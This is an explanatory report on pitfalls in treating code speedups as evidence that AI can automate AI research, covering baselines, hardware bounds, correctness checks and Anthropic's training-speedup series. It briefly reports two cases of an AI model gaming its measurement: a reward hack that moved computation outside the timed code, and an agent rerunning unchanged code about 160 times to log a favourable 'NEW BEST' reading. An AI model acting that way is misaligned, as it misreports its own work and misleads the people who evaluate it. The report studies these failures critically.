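# Pitfalls in reporting speedups as evidence of automated AI research

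## What a speedup is and how it became evidence about AI research

A speedup is the running time of an old program divided by the running time of a new one that does the same job. If the old program takes 10 seconds and the new one takes 2, the speedup is 5, or 5×. Specialists in high-performance computing, the branch of engineering that works with the largest and fastest machines, have quoted speedups for decades and argued over them for almost as long. More recently, AI developers have started to treat speedups as a sign of how far AI can automate AI research. They give an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it write and run code over many steps) a working program, ask it for a faster one, and measure the speedup.

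A speedup is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The new program may do slightly less than the old one did, the old one may be slow for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem, and measured times usually vary between runs. A reader therefore can't tell from the number alone whether a 50× speedup is a feat of engineering or an artifact of how it was measured.

### A small example

*KernelBench*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's public collection of 250 tasks for language models, illustrates its format with a short example. The baseline is a program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, that adds two lists of 128 random numbers on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The language model has to replace the addition with its own kernel, a small program that does one computation, usually on a GPU. The speedup is the baseline's running time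 divided by that of the new version. In this example, the model's answer is a short piece of CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its chips, that gives each pair of numbers to a separate thread so the additions run in parallel.

A task of this sort, in which an agent must make given code faster while the results stay acceptable, is an optimization task. The software that runs the submission, checks its output and times it is the harness. KernelBench's harness makes five sets of random inputs, runs both programs on each, and compares the outputs. It allows a tolerance of 0.01, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the number, because two correct programs can round differently. Only a kernel that passes on all five sets gets a speedup:

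speedup = baseline's running time ÷ new program's running time

Suppose PyTorch takes 10 microseconds to do the addition. A kernel that takes 8 microseconds has a speedup of 1.25×, while one that takes 12.5 microseconds has a speedup of 0.8×, so it is slower than PyTorch.

Adding two short lists leaves little to improve, but other tasks in the collection leave more. One asks for a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling in sequence. Running them as separate steps means writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a single kernel for all four that avoided this memory traffic and ran about three times as fast. Another task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The PyTorch code builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and carries out the full multiplication.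 Several models instead wrote kernels that multiply each row of the ordinary matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which gives the same answer with a speedup of more than 12×. Both speedups are real, but the first comes from using the hardware better and the second from skipping unnecessary work.

### Why developers test agents this way

Making code faster is a routine part of AI research. Stanford Scaling Intelligence describes a researcher with a promising new attention mechanism, the component a language model uses to relate words to one another. The first version runs five times slower than ordinary attention, and the researcher spends weeks writing kernels before anyone can tell whether the idea is good. Established designs have been tuned for years, so a better design can lose a comparison only because its code is worse. Faster code also reduces energy costs. The same group cites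 an estimate that ChatGPT uses over half a million kilowatt-hours a day. If energy use falls in proportion to running time, a 5% cut in running time would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours a day. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it included a kernel task because, it said, improving kernels is "a crucial skill for accelerating frontier model capability".

The score also takes very little effort to produce. Judging a research idea takes an expert and often months of waiting, whereas a harness can measure a speedup with a reference output and a clock. The agent can use the same signal while it works, rewriting the code, running it, timing it and trying again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of AI development AI now does, describes this as "a miniature version of an experimental research loop". The description is fair, except that in this loop somebody else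 has already chosen the question and the measure of success.

A speedup also has no maximum short of what the hardware physically allows. When a test does have a maximum score, it stops separating models once they all come near it, a problem called saturation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report on tests that a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic stopped reporting tasks scored between 0 and 1 because recent models all did about equally well on them. It kept mainly tasks with unbounded scores, including speedups. However, an open-ended score can keep rising long after it has stopped measuring what its designers intended.

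KernelBench's three main levels progress from single operations to short chains of operations to complete neural networks. AlgoTune covers a broader kind of optimization task, general numerical code. The model receives a function from mathematics, science or computing, typically one that calls an established library, and must write a version that returns equally good answers in less time. A better algorithm can help as much as better use of the chip.

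GSO and SWE-Perf test agents on a whole repository, which is the complete source code of a software project. Each task is based on a change in a real project's history that made the software faster. The agent gets the code as it was before that change and tries to speed it up, and its result is compared with the developer's. Much of the difficulty is finding which parts of the code, among thousands of files, take the most time to run.

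Training code is the kind of code closest to the work of an AI company. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time. Because the target is a level of quality, they may change the learning method and the network's design as well as the code. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a constrained version called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports METR's findings. METR judged the model markedly better at the task than two earlier Anthropic models, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's training had specifically targeted tasks like this one.

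### Anthropic's training-speedup series

Anthropic's results on one test show how widely a speedup can be used as evidence, and this report uses them as its running example. In the test, a model receives a program that trains a small language model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must pass the same checks as the original. The code runs on an ordinary processor (a CPU), without the GPUs or similar chips that companies use to train their large models. In each trial, the model may try many versions, and the fastest one that passes counts. The headline number is the average of these best results across trials, roughly 30 per model in the latest round.

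Anthropic first used the speedup tasks as a safety test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model passes certain thresholds, and in 2025 one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The tasks served as rule-out evaluations, meaning that a low speedup would show that a model lacked this ability, but a high one would not prove that the model had it. Anthropic set the mark for the training task at 4×, the speedup an expert's reference solution had reached. Claude Opus 4 averaged 2.993×. Along with surveys of staff and other tests, this result supported the conclusion that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

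A year later, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that speedups had risen from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimated that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×, and concluded that Claude had gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year" at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. Anthropic cautioned in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Some posts that repeat these figures wrongly date the Opus 4 result to 2024, which makes the rise appear to have taken longer.

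The next model made the series longer and also less straightforward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives an average of 69.61×. It also discloses a fault in every earlier run of the test. The rented machines had not all had the same type of processor, so a model's score depended partly on which machine it happened to get. Anthropic fixed the processor type and ran the recent models again. The result is three sets of numbers for what looks like one series:

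| Model | Card of May 2025 or April 2026 | "Published" value in the June 2026 card | June 2026 re-run, fixed processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.993× | 2.993× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 32.64× |
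| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 69.61× |

The first two columns should match, but they differ for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The 34× for Opus 4.6 probably comes from repeated tests, which Anthropic ran before the April card after finding a bug that limited how much text the model could process at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why the figure for Mythos Preview changed from 51.91× in April to 42.42× in June. The June card also corrects a misprint in an earlier card, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the Opus 4.5 speedup of 16.53× instead of the 22.33× that Anthropic's analysis had produced.

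Even on the fixed processor, the average rose from 3.95× to 69.61× between models released about thirteen months apart, a factor of almost 18. Quoting "3× to 69.6×" combines the start of one series with the end of another and inflates the factor to 23. Mixing the series distorts the latest step more. Mythos 5 appears to improve on Mythos Preview by 34% when compared with the April figure of 51.91×, but the improvement is 14% on the same processor, and Anthropic itself calls the difference "moderate".

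The speedups did not rise with every release either. Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and treated the result as good enough, though its strongest attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A speedup therefore depends on how long a model keeps trying to improve its result, as well as on its skill.

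Equal distances on a chart of speedups stand for very unequal amounts of time saved. At the re-run speedups, a 100-minute training job would take about 25 minutes with Opus 4 (3.95×), about 6 minutes with Opus 4.5 (16.45×), 99 seconds with Mythos Preview (60.81×) and 86 seconds with Mythos 5 (69.61×). The last step adds nearly 9 to the multiple but saves only 13 seconds. It may still have been hard to achieve, since late improvements are often the hardest to find.

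### Twelve ways to fool the masses

High-performance computing went through a similar episode at the start of the 1990s, when the field was split over what a supercomputer should look like. Hager, in *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers*, recalls a question attributed to Seymour Cray, whose machines then dominated the field: would you rather plow with two strong oxen or 1024 chickens? The oxen stood for Cray's computers, which had a few very fast processors, and the chickens for massively parallel machines such as the Connection Machine, which spread a job over many weaker processors.

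David H. Bailey worked on highly parallel computers at NASA's Ames Research Center and knew that they often struggled to match the running times of the best conventional supercomputers. He also noticed that papers and talks in his field seldom disclosed this. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* (Bailey, 1991) collects the methods of concealment he had observed and presents them satirically as advice.

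Several of Bailey's twelve recommendations concern the baseline. One is to compare the new machine with untuned code on a Cray, removing any tuning already there. If someone insists on a direct comparison of running times, he suggests comparing against an obsolete program on obsolete hardware, so that one can announce a result "100 times faster than a VAX 11/780". In his setting, a speedup meant the gain from using many processors instead of one, and he advises making the single-processor version slow enough that the gain looks perfect. Hager's new list, drawn up two decades later, puts reporting speedup instead of absolute performance first and slowing down the code second.

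Much of Bailey's list applies to AI agents with little change. He suggests quoting results in 32-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise, against a rival's results in 64-bit. A GPU kernel can likewise gain time by computing with fewer digits than the baseline. Stanford Scaling Intelligence chose its generous tolerance partly to permit this and disclosed that choice, so the practice is misleading only when someone quotes the speedup without the tolerance. Bailey also suggests timing the innermost part of a program and presenting the result as the speed of the entire application. The modern equivalent is to read a 50× speedup on a small training script as a 50× speedup in training, or even in research. Anthropic cautions against the first reading in the footnote to its own figures.

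Bailey also suggests timing one's own program on an idle machine and the rival's on a busy one, or publishing one's own best run and the rival's worst. Anthropic unintentionally produced a milder form of this problem because its processors varied, and some models got faster machines than others. Bailey also mocked researchers who rewrote the critical parts of a program in low-level code without saying so. In a kernel benchmark, that rewriting is the assignment, so the concern is instead whether anyone has optimized the baseline as carefully.

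Bailey's satire assumes an author who knows that a result is mediocre and decides how to make it look better, so an honest author could avoid nearly all of the twelve tricks by declining to use them. With an agent, the misleading step can happen before any person sees a number. Anthropic recorded an instance in the training task itself, where Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed part only had to look up the finished answer. Researchers call this a reward hack, a submission that raises the score without doing the work that the score should measure. Anthropic found the hack by checking the transcripts. The company excluded trials that failed validation, and people reviewed every top-scoring trial by hand.

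In a second case, from ordinary use, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After it finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a favorable reading. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one reading of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". That reading was 1.4% faster than the median, but the program had not changed. The agent used Bailey's best-of-many-runs trick without anyone asking it to.

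An honest person can therefore publish a false speedup, so the procedure matters more than it did for Bailey's readers. It consists of a series of decisions, and a mistake in an early one undermines the later ones. Researchers first choose a baseline and check that the faster program still does the same job. They then time both programs fairly, decide which runs, settings and tasks to report, and combine the speedups into one figure. If the faster code is only a component, its effect on the whole workload needs a separate calculation. After these steps, researchers can consider what the result implies about automating research and how to word the claim. In 2015, Torsten Hoefler and Roberto Belli answered Bailey's twelve ways with twelve rules for reporting performance results.

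## Choosing what to compare with

Suppose an agent writes a program that finishes a calculation in 2 seconds, and four older programs do the same calculation on the same machine. The slowest uses a naive loop that handles one number at a time. The second is vectorized, so it processes many numbers with each instruction. The third calls a tuned library, and an expert wrote the fourth by hand for this machine.

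| Baseline | Baseline's running time | Speedup of the agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Naive loop | 400 s | 200× |
| Vectorized code | 20 s | 10× |
| Tuned library | 4 s | 2× |
| Expert code | 2.5 s | 1.25× |

All four speedups are correct, and the agent's program is the same in every row. Only the baseline differs, and it changes the result by a factor of 160. That is far more than the difference between Claude Opus 4's and Claude Mythos 5's results on Anthropic's training task, which is a factor of almost 18.

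### What speaks for each baseline

In most optimization tasks, the baseline is the starting code that the agent receives. Everyone can run it, and the speedup measures only what the agent added. However, whoever sets the task also decides how slow that code is, and this choice can greatly change the speedup. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31× (METR, 2026). One estimate that METR cites puts the total speedup at 707× on fixed hardware if the starting point is instead the original training of GPT-2 in 2019.

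An early starting point also leaves a lot of room for known improvements. A METR researcher, helped by Claude, rated how original each record's idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, from installing a newer version of PyTorch to changing the batch size in stages, gave a combined speedup of about 21×. Speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas added only a factor of about 1.5 to reach the full 31×. An agent that starts from the 2024 code can get a large speedup mostly by applying techniques that others have published.

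For GPU kernels, the usual baseline is PyTorch in its default eager mode, which runs a program one operation at a time. Many people run their code this way, and it works for almost any model. PyTorch can also compile a program first, merging operations automatically to save memory traffic. Compiled PyTorch is often the more useful baseline, because a new kernel has little practical value if the compiler already does as well. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford (2026) kept the eager baseline in *KernelBench-Verified*, their re-examination of KernelBench, partly because compilation fails on many real programs. They add that a compiled baseline would have made their models look worse on chains of operations and complete networks.

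A vendor library is a harder test for standard operations. Nvidia's cuBLAS, for instance, contains matrix routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips. PyTorch already calls cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, so the eager baseline may be much stronger on that operation than readers expect. Unusual combinations of operations may have no library routine to compare with.

A claim that an agent outperforms experts needs the best human version as its baseline, along with some account of the effort behind it. Anthropic's expert solution to the training task, a 4× speedup, took hours of work, while the NanoGPT record of March 2026 took 36 contributors nearly two years. Either could be called "the human baseline", but beating the second is a much stronger result.

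### The hardware limit

None of these baselines shows how much faster a program could still become. A roofline bound does, because it estimates the shortest time the hardware allows. A processor can do only so many calculations per second and can move only so many bytes per second to and from its memory. The program can't finish until it has done both, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

roofline bound = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

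*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound for each of 235 kernel problems, which a team at Nvidia took from 124 AI models. ("SOL" stands for speed of light, Nvidia's term for the hardware limit.) One problem is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It has to move about 126 million bytes, and the GPU can move 8 trillion per second, so the data traffic needs at least 0.016 milliseconds. The calculations need 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the bound. Once a kernel runs in that time, reducing memory traffic wouldn't make it faster.

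Such bounds show that the same speedup should count differently on different tasks. *SOLAR* (2026), which covers the tool behind these estimates, reports that the bound on KernelBench is typically 4.3× faster than eager PyTorch for single operations, 21.6× for short chains of operations and 54.6× for complete networks. A 4× speedup is therefore close to the physical limit on a typical single operation, but leaves room for a further speedup of more than 13× on a typical complete network.

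Lin and colleagues plotted each kernel's speedup over PyTorch against its remaining distance from the bound and found almost no correlation (r = 0.10). A kernel can run 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware requires. They propose a score that uses both ends of the range:

SOL score = (baseline − bound) ÷ [(new program − bound) + (baseline − bound)]

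A program as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. In the opening example, suppose the bound is 1.5 seconds. With the expert code as baseline, the agent's program scores 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. With the library as baseline it scores 0.83, and with the naive loop 0.999. The score therefore still depends on the baseline, although it can't grow without limit. Nvidia keeps its scoring baselines private and may replace them with faster ones, so scores from different releases of the benchmark may not be comparable. The published experiment used the PyTorch reference code as baseline, and agents reached a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to removing about 63% of the baseline's time above the bound.

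The bound is an estimate and can be too low or too high. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), an analysis that leaves out the limited memory on the chip gives a time that no real kernel can reach, because real kernels must fetch some data more than once. An analysis that leaves out lower precision, or zeros in the data, gives a time that a good kernel can beat. Nvidia's tool uses only the shapes of the data, not the values, so it can miss mathematical shortcuts such as skipping the zeros in a diagonal matrix. When a kernel beats the bound, Lin and colleagues treat this as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

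### Equal conditions

Whatever the baseline, the comparison is fair only if both programs use the same numerical precision and hardware and have had similar tuning.

Numerical precision affects speed. Bailey (2009), in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, notes that many systems ran nearly twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. He accepts 32-bit results if the author states the precision and explains why it is sufficient. He could work out one award-winning paper's precision only from a passage on memory bandwidth, which mentioned that each number took up four bytes. AI agents also gain speed by lowering precision. The most common exploit among submissions to SOL-ExecBench was to calculate in lower precision and convert the answer back to the required format. Lin and colleagues found it in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of submissions. They allow lower precision where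 the data types match and the result stays within a tight tolerance.

Unequal tuning is harder to spot, because a running time doesn't show how much work went into the program. Bailey describes a paper on a defense application whose graph seemed to show a parallel computer far ahead of a conventional vector machine, but in the underlying table the parallel computer was faster only on the largest problem. Its lead there was a factor of about six, and the vector machine's time was an estimate. On the smallest problem, the vector machine took 16 seconds and the parallel one more than 8 minutes. The vector code was also unoptimized, according to the paper. An agent can create a similar imbalance by trying hundreds of versions of its own program while the baseline runs with default settings. Nvidia's team addressed this by having agents optimize the baselines too, over several rounds and under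 the same checks.

Hardware is the most obvious condition, yet many papers have got it wrong. Before 2010, they reported that GPUs ran programs 10 to 1000 times faster than CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested this on 14 kernels with an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. They tuned most of the kernels separately for each chip and used the best existing code for the rest. On average, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster.

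| Kernel | Earlier claim for GPUs | Result of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114× | 5× |
| Option pricing | 50× | 1.8× |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50× | 1.9× |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40× | 3× |
| Histogram | 40× | 1.8× |

The GPU's advantage exceeded 10× on only one kernel, a collision test that could use the GPU's special circuits for graphics textures. The CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics calculation. A roofline argument would already have cast doubt on the largest claim, a 114× speedup for the fluid simulation. The simulation spends its time moving data, and this GPU's memory was less than five times as fast as the CPU's, so most of the speedup must come from something else. Lee and colleagues blame unoptimized CPU code in many of the earlier studies, and also mention comparisons of a high-performance GPU with a mobile CPU.

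Lee and colleagues' own comparison was not neutral either. They all worked for Intel, which makes CPUs, and the blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a two-year-old GPU, the GTX280, with a recent CPU. This is a fair objection to the average speedup of 2.5×, but a newer GPU would have had to be 40 times faster than the GTX280 to bring the average back to 100×. The comparison also left out the time needed to copy data to and from the GPU, which made the GPU look faster.

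Anyone who compares an AI agent's GPU program with a CPU program should say so. Moving a calculation from the CPU to the GPU may be a sensible improvement, but much of the speedup comes from the chip. A second baseline, such as a standard GPU library, would show how much the agent's code adds.

### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed how much one baseline setting can affect a reported speedup. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. PyTorch uses them for 32-bit matrices only if the programmer turns on a setting that allows a slightly less precise format, TF32. KernelBench's standard baseline left this setting off. A language model's kernel could therefore get a large speedup just by using the Tensor Cores, which any PyTorch user can enable with one line of code.

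Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the baseline, which made it more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems. They also tested each kernel on altered inputs to catch wrong answers, measured memory use, and removed three defective problems from the original 250. Each of the seven models wrote five kernels per problem without a chance to test or revise them, and the fastest correct one counted.

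The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43× under the standard protocol. Its average under the new one was 0.88×, which means its kernels were slower on average than ordinary PyTorch. The other six models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and the other models did so on 40% to 51%. GPT-5.5's average is below 1× because its slowdowns were larger than its speedups.

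On chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the baseline. Turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×. The new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

The new comparison is also biased. Zhang and colleagues replaced the baseline's running times but didn't ask the models for new kernels. A kernel that passes its matrix multiplication to cuBLAS with TF32 off is now compared with a baseline that has TF32 on. They acknowledge that this penalizes such kernels and consider the penalty appropriate. In one of their examples, the matrix multiplication takes about 0.8 of PyTorch's 0.95 milliseconds. GPT-5.5 left that step to cuBLAS and merged the smaller steps after it, but its kernel took almost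 five times as long as PyTorch's. The smaller steps are very unlikely to explain the slowdown, so the multiplication probably ran without the Tensor Cores.

A further experiment avoids the problem by using BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch turns on the Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on chains of operations and 1.12× on complete networks, but still only 0.90× on single operations. Five of the seven models beat PyTorch on the chains. Fewer kernels were correct (84.5% instead of 99% for GPT-5.5 on chains), and the averages leave out the failures. Even so, this suggests that models can write kernels faster than a well-configured baseline. KernelBench-Verified therefore discredits the 1.43× figure, but it doesn't show that language models are bad at writing kernels. It is even weaker evidence against agents, which can run their code and improve it.

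A faster kernel can also use more memory, which running times don't measure. Peak memory use was higher than PyTorch's for 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels. Such a kernel might not run at all on a GPU whose memory is already nearly full.

### Level and trend in Anthropic's series

Anthropic measures its training speedups against the starting code, so a figure such as 69.61× means little on its own. In footnote 7 of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tells readers not to anchor on the absolute multiple. It considers like-for-like comparisons between models, or with a skilled human on the same task, more informative.

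There is a good mathematical reason for this advice. When two models work on the same task, the baseline cancels out:

speedup of model B ÷ speedup of model A = A's running time ÷ B's running time

In the June 2026 re-run, Claude Opus 4 reached a 3.95× speedup and Claude Mythos 5 reached 69.61×, a ratio of 17.6. If the baseline were the expert's 4× solution, the same programs would score about 0.99× and 17.4×. The choice of baseline changes each model's score but not the ratio between them.

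However, the starting code is also what the models have to improve, and this effect doesn't cancel. If Anthropic had given both models a program that was already 30 times faster, Opus 4 would presumably have returned something at least as fast. If Mythos 5 had still reached the same final speed, its program would have been at most 2.3 times as fast as Opus 4's. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the steepness of the rise, which partly reflects how many easy improvements Anthropic left in the code. Newer models may also have seen more published optimizations during training, a problem that METR raises for the NanoGPT speedrun.

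The hardware limit distorts the trend at the other end. The step from Claude Mythos Preview (60.81×) to Mythos 5 (69.61×) saves only seconds on a 100-minute job, and how impressive that is depends on how much time anyone could still have saved:

| If the hardware limit were at | Share of the remaining avoidable time that Mythos 5 removed |
|---|---|
| 1000× | 13% |
| 100× | 32% |
| 75× | 67% |

So the same 14% rise could be a modest improvement or most of the improvement possible. Near the limit, the series would flatten even if the models kept getting better, and readers might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled. A roofline bound for the task would help tell these cases apart.

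### Share of the gap to a human record

Another option is to report how much of the distance between a baseline and a human record an agent has covered. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI infrastructure company published in August 2026, does this for 153 runs by 18 models. The runs used a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, the small updates by which a model learns, instead of time. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the human record stood at 2,600:

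share of the gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Fable 5 achieved most of what human experts had on a problem they had worked on intensively. As a ratio, though, its result is only 1.21× and the human record only 1.27×, which look trivial next to Anthropic's 69.61×. The scale's main advantage is that it reflects how hard the remaining improvements are, which a multiple can't do.

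But the human record changes over time. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) put the best human result at 2,990 steps. With that figure in the formula, Fable 5 would have closed 188% of the gap. The newer record of 2,600 was still unconfirmed when Prime Intellect used it. The baseline is also debatable. The public leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had also already beaten the best human result in May, with 2,930 steps. If people build on such results, it will become harder to say which records are human.

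The percentages are also less precise than they look. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, or almost 8 percentage points. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, but for very different lengths of time. Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days and GPT-5.5 for 1.1 days, according to the results table in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. After its first 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap.

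Finally, the scale gives every saved step the same weight, although the last steps before a record are usually the hardest to save. A scale based on cost could account for this. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, and proposed comparing what people and agents achieve for the same budget.

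## Checking that the faster program still does the job

A speedup means nothing until someone has checked the faster program's output, because a program that is allowed to return wrong answers can be made as fast as you like. Checking is difficult because a faster program usually performs its operations in a different order and so rounds differently. The test harness has to accept these small differences and still reject real errors.

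### What the check covers

KernelBench's check is typical. Its five sets of random inputs all have the same shape (the same number of rows and columns, for example) and the same number format. Each number in the new kernel's output passes if

|new − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

The relative tolerance matters most for large numbers. The absolute tolerance is for numbers near zero, where a harmless rounding error can be large in relative terms. KernelBench has since lowered both tolerances from 0.01 to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, but they are still 0.01 for 16-bit numbers.

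Each part of this procedure can let a wrong program through. A GPU kernel usually splits its data into blocks of, say, 256 numbers, and the last block is often only partly full. If the test uses only one shape and its size is a multiple of 256, it won't catch a mistake in handling partly full blocks. Five random draws from one distribution are unlikely to contain extreme values, and draws between 0 and 1 never contain a negative number. The tolerance can also be larger than the correct answers.

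### When zeros pass

Softmax, a standard step in neural networks, turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns 0 everywhere would therefore have a typical error of 0.0000025. The check allows an error of slightly more than 0.0001, about 40 times larger, so the kernel would pass without calculating softmax.

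Martínez and Sorensen (2026) prove in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that an output of all zeros always passes this task's check. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no exponential exceeds 2.72 and each row's exponentials add up to at least 393,216. No correct output can therefore exceed 0.000007, which is close enough to zero for zeros to pass. The check also accepted three broken kernels that they tried. One lacked a step that makes threads wait for each other, one skipped half of the outputs, and one stored every result one place too far to the right.

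In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, reported such kernels among their own results. They had tested language models on 60 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in a 16-bit format, and zeros passed on four of them:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in 32-bit (0.0001) | Zeros pass in 16-bit (0.01) |
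|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum of a row | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Two incorrect softmax kernels had passed this check. One scored a 283× speedup but had filled in only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it because no kernel limited by memory traffic could be that fast. The other applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its 1.741× speedup looked plausible, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Nobody had trained the models to exploit this check. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest one that passes would be more likely to end up with such a kernel.

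Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that scale with the answers. One divides the total error by the total size of the correct output and allows up to 2%. A kernel that returns zeros has an error of 100% on this measure, however small the correct numbers are. Another uses a known property of the operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. It is easy to set a tolerance that is too large for the outputs by accident. In one of the tasks they wrote themselves, the largest output was at first only 1.25 times the tolerance.

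### Why wrong programs pass

Tiny outputs are only one reason a faulty kernel can pass. The kernel may also contain an unintentional bug that the tests miss, be numerically unstable, work only for the test's inputs, or skip the computation altogether.

**Honest bugs.** *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) studied how well honest bugs can be found by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The main test used 15 correct kernels and 9 with a planted bug typical of language models, such as a forgotten square root. Sarkar ran each kernel on 30 inputs in each of two number formats, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1025, and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference. The fuzzer caught all 9 buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more kernel of each kind, it classified all 26 correctly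 on five types of GPU.

One of the planted bugs shows why awkward sizes matter. A softmax kernel should treat the empty places in its last block as minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0. The buggy version treats them as 0, and since the exponential of 0 is 1, each empty place adds 1 to the row's sum. The result is correct for a row of 256 numbers, which leaves no empty places, but wrong for a row of 3, which does. This kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes and none of 10 tests that used only regular sizes.

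Sarkar also reports that a conventional check with one fixed shape passed all nine buggy kernels. This seems inconsistent with the tolerances KernelBench uses. For example, one of the kernels leaves out a factor of ½ and so returns twice the right answer, which a tolerance of 0.0001 would catch on ordinary inputs. Sarkar acknowledges that the bugs were planted by hand, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes. The study is good evidence that fuzzing catches these bugs, but weaker evidence that existing harnesses miss them.

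**Numerical instability.** An unstable program uses the right formula but becomes inaccurate, or fails completely, on some inputs. Standard softmax code first subtracts the largest number in the row from every entry, because the exponential of anything above about 88 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. A kernel that skips this step does less computation and is accurate on inputs between 0 and 1, but it returns an invalid result if the row contains a 100.

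Rounding can also make a harness reject a program whose logic is right. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix-vector multiplication kernel that adds about a million products from left to right. It failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they switched to a summation method that tracks rounding errors, the difference fell to about 0.03 and the kernel passed. They describe the outputs as around 1 in size, but a difference of 0.03 can pass only if the outputs are around 300 or more, so the textbook kernel's relative error must have been much smaller than it would be for outputs around 1. The textbook kernel was probably less accurate than PyTorch, since the more careful sum agreed with PyTorch's result. Whether it was too inaccurate depends on what the result is for.

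The tolerance therefore also determines which optimizations pass the check. Five other matrix multiplications failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. They were written in Triton, a GPU kernel language that uses the faster, less precise TF32 format by default. All five passed at 0.0001 with full 32-bit precision, but that setting is considerably slower.

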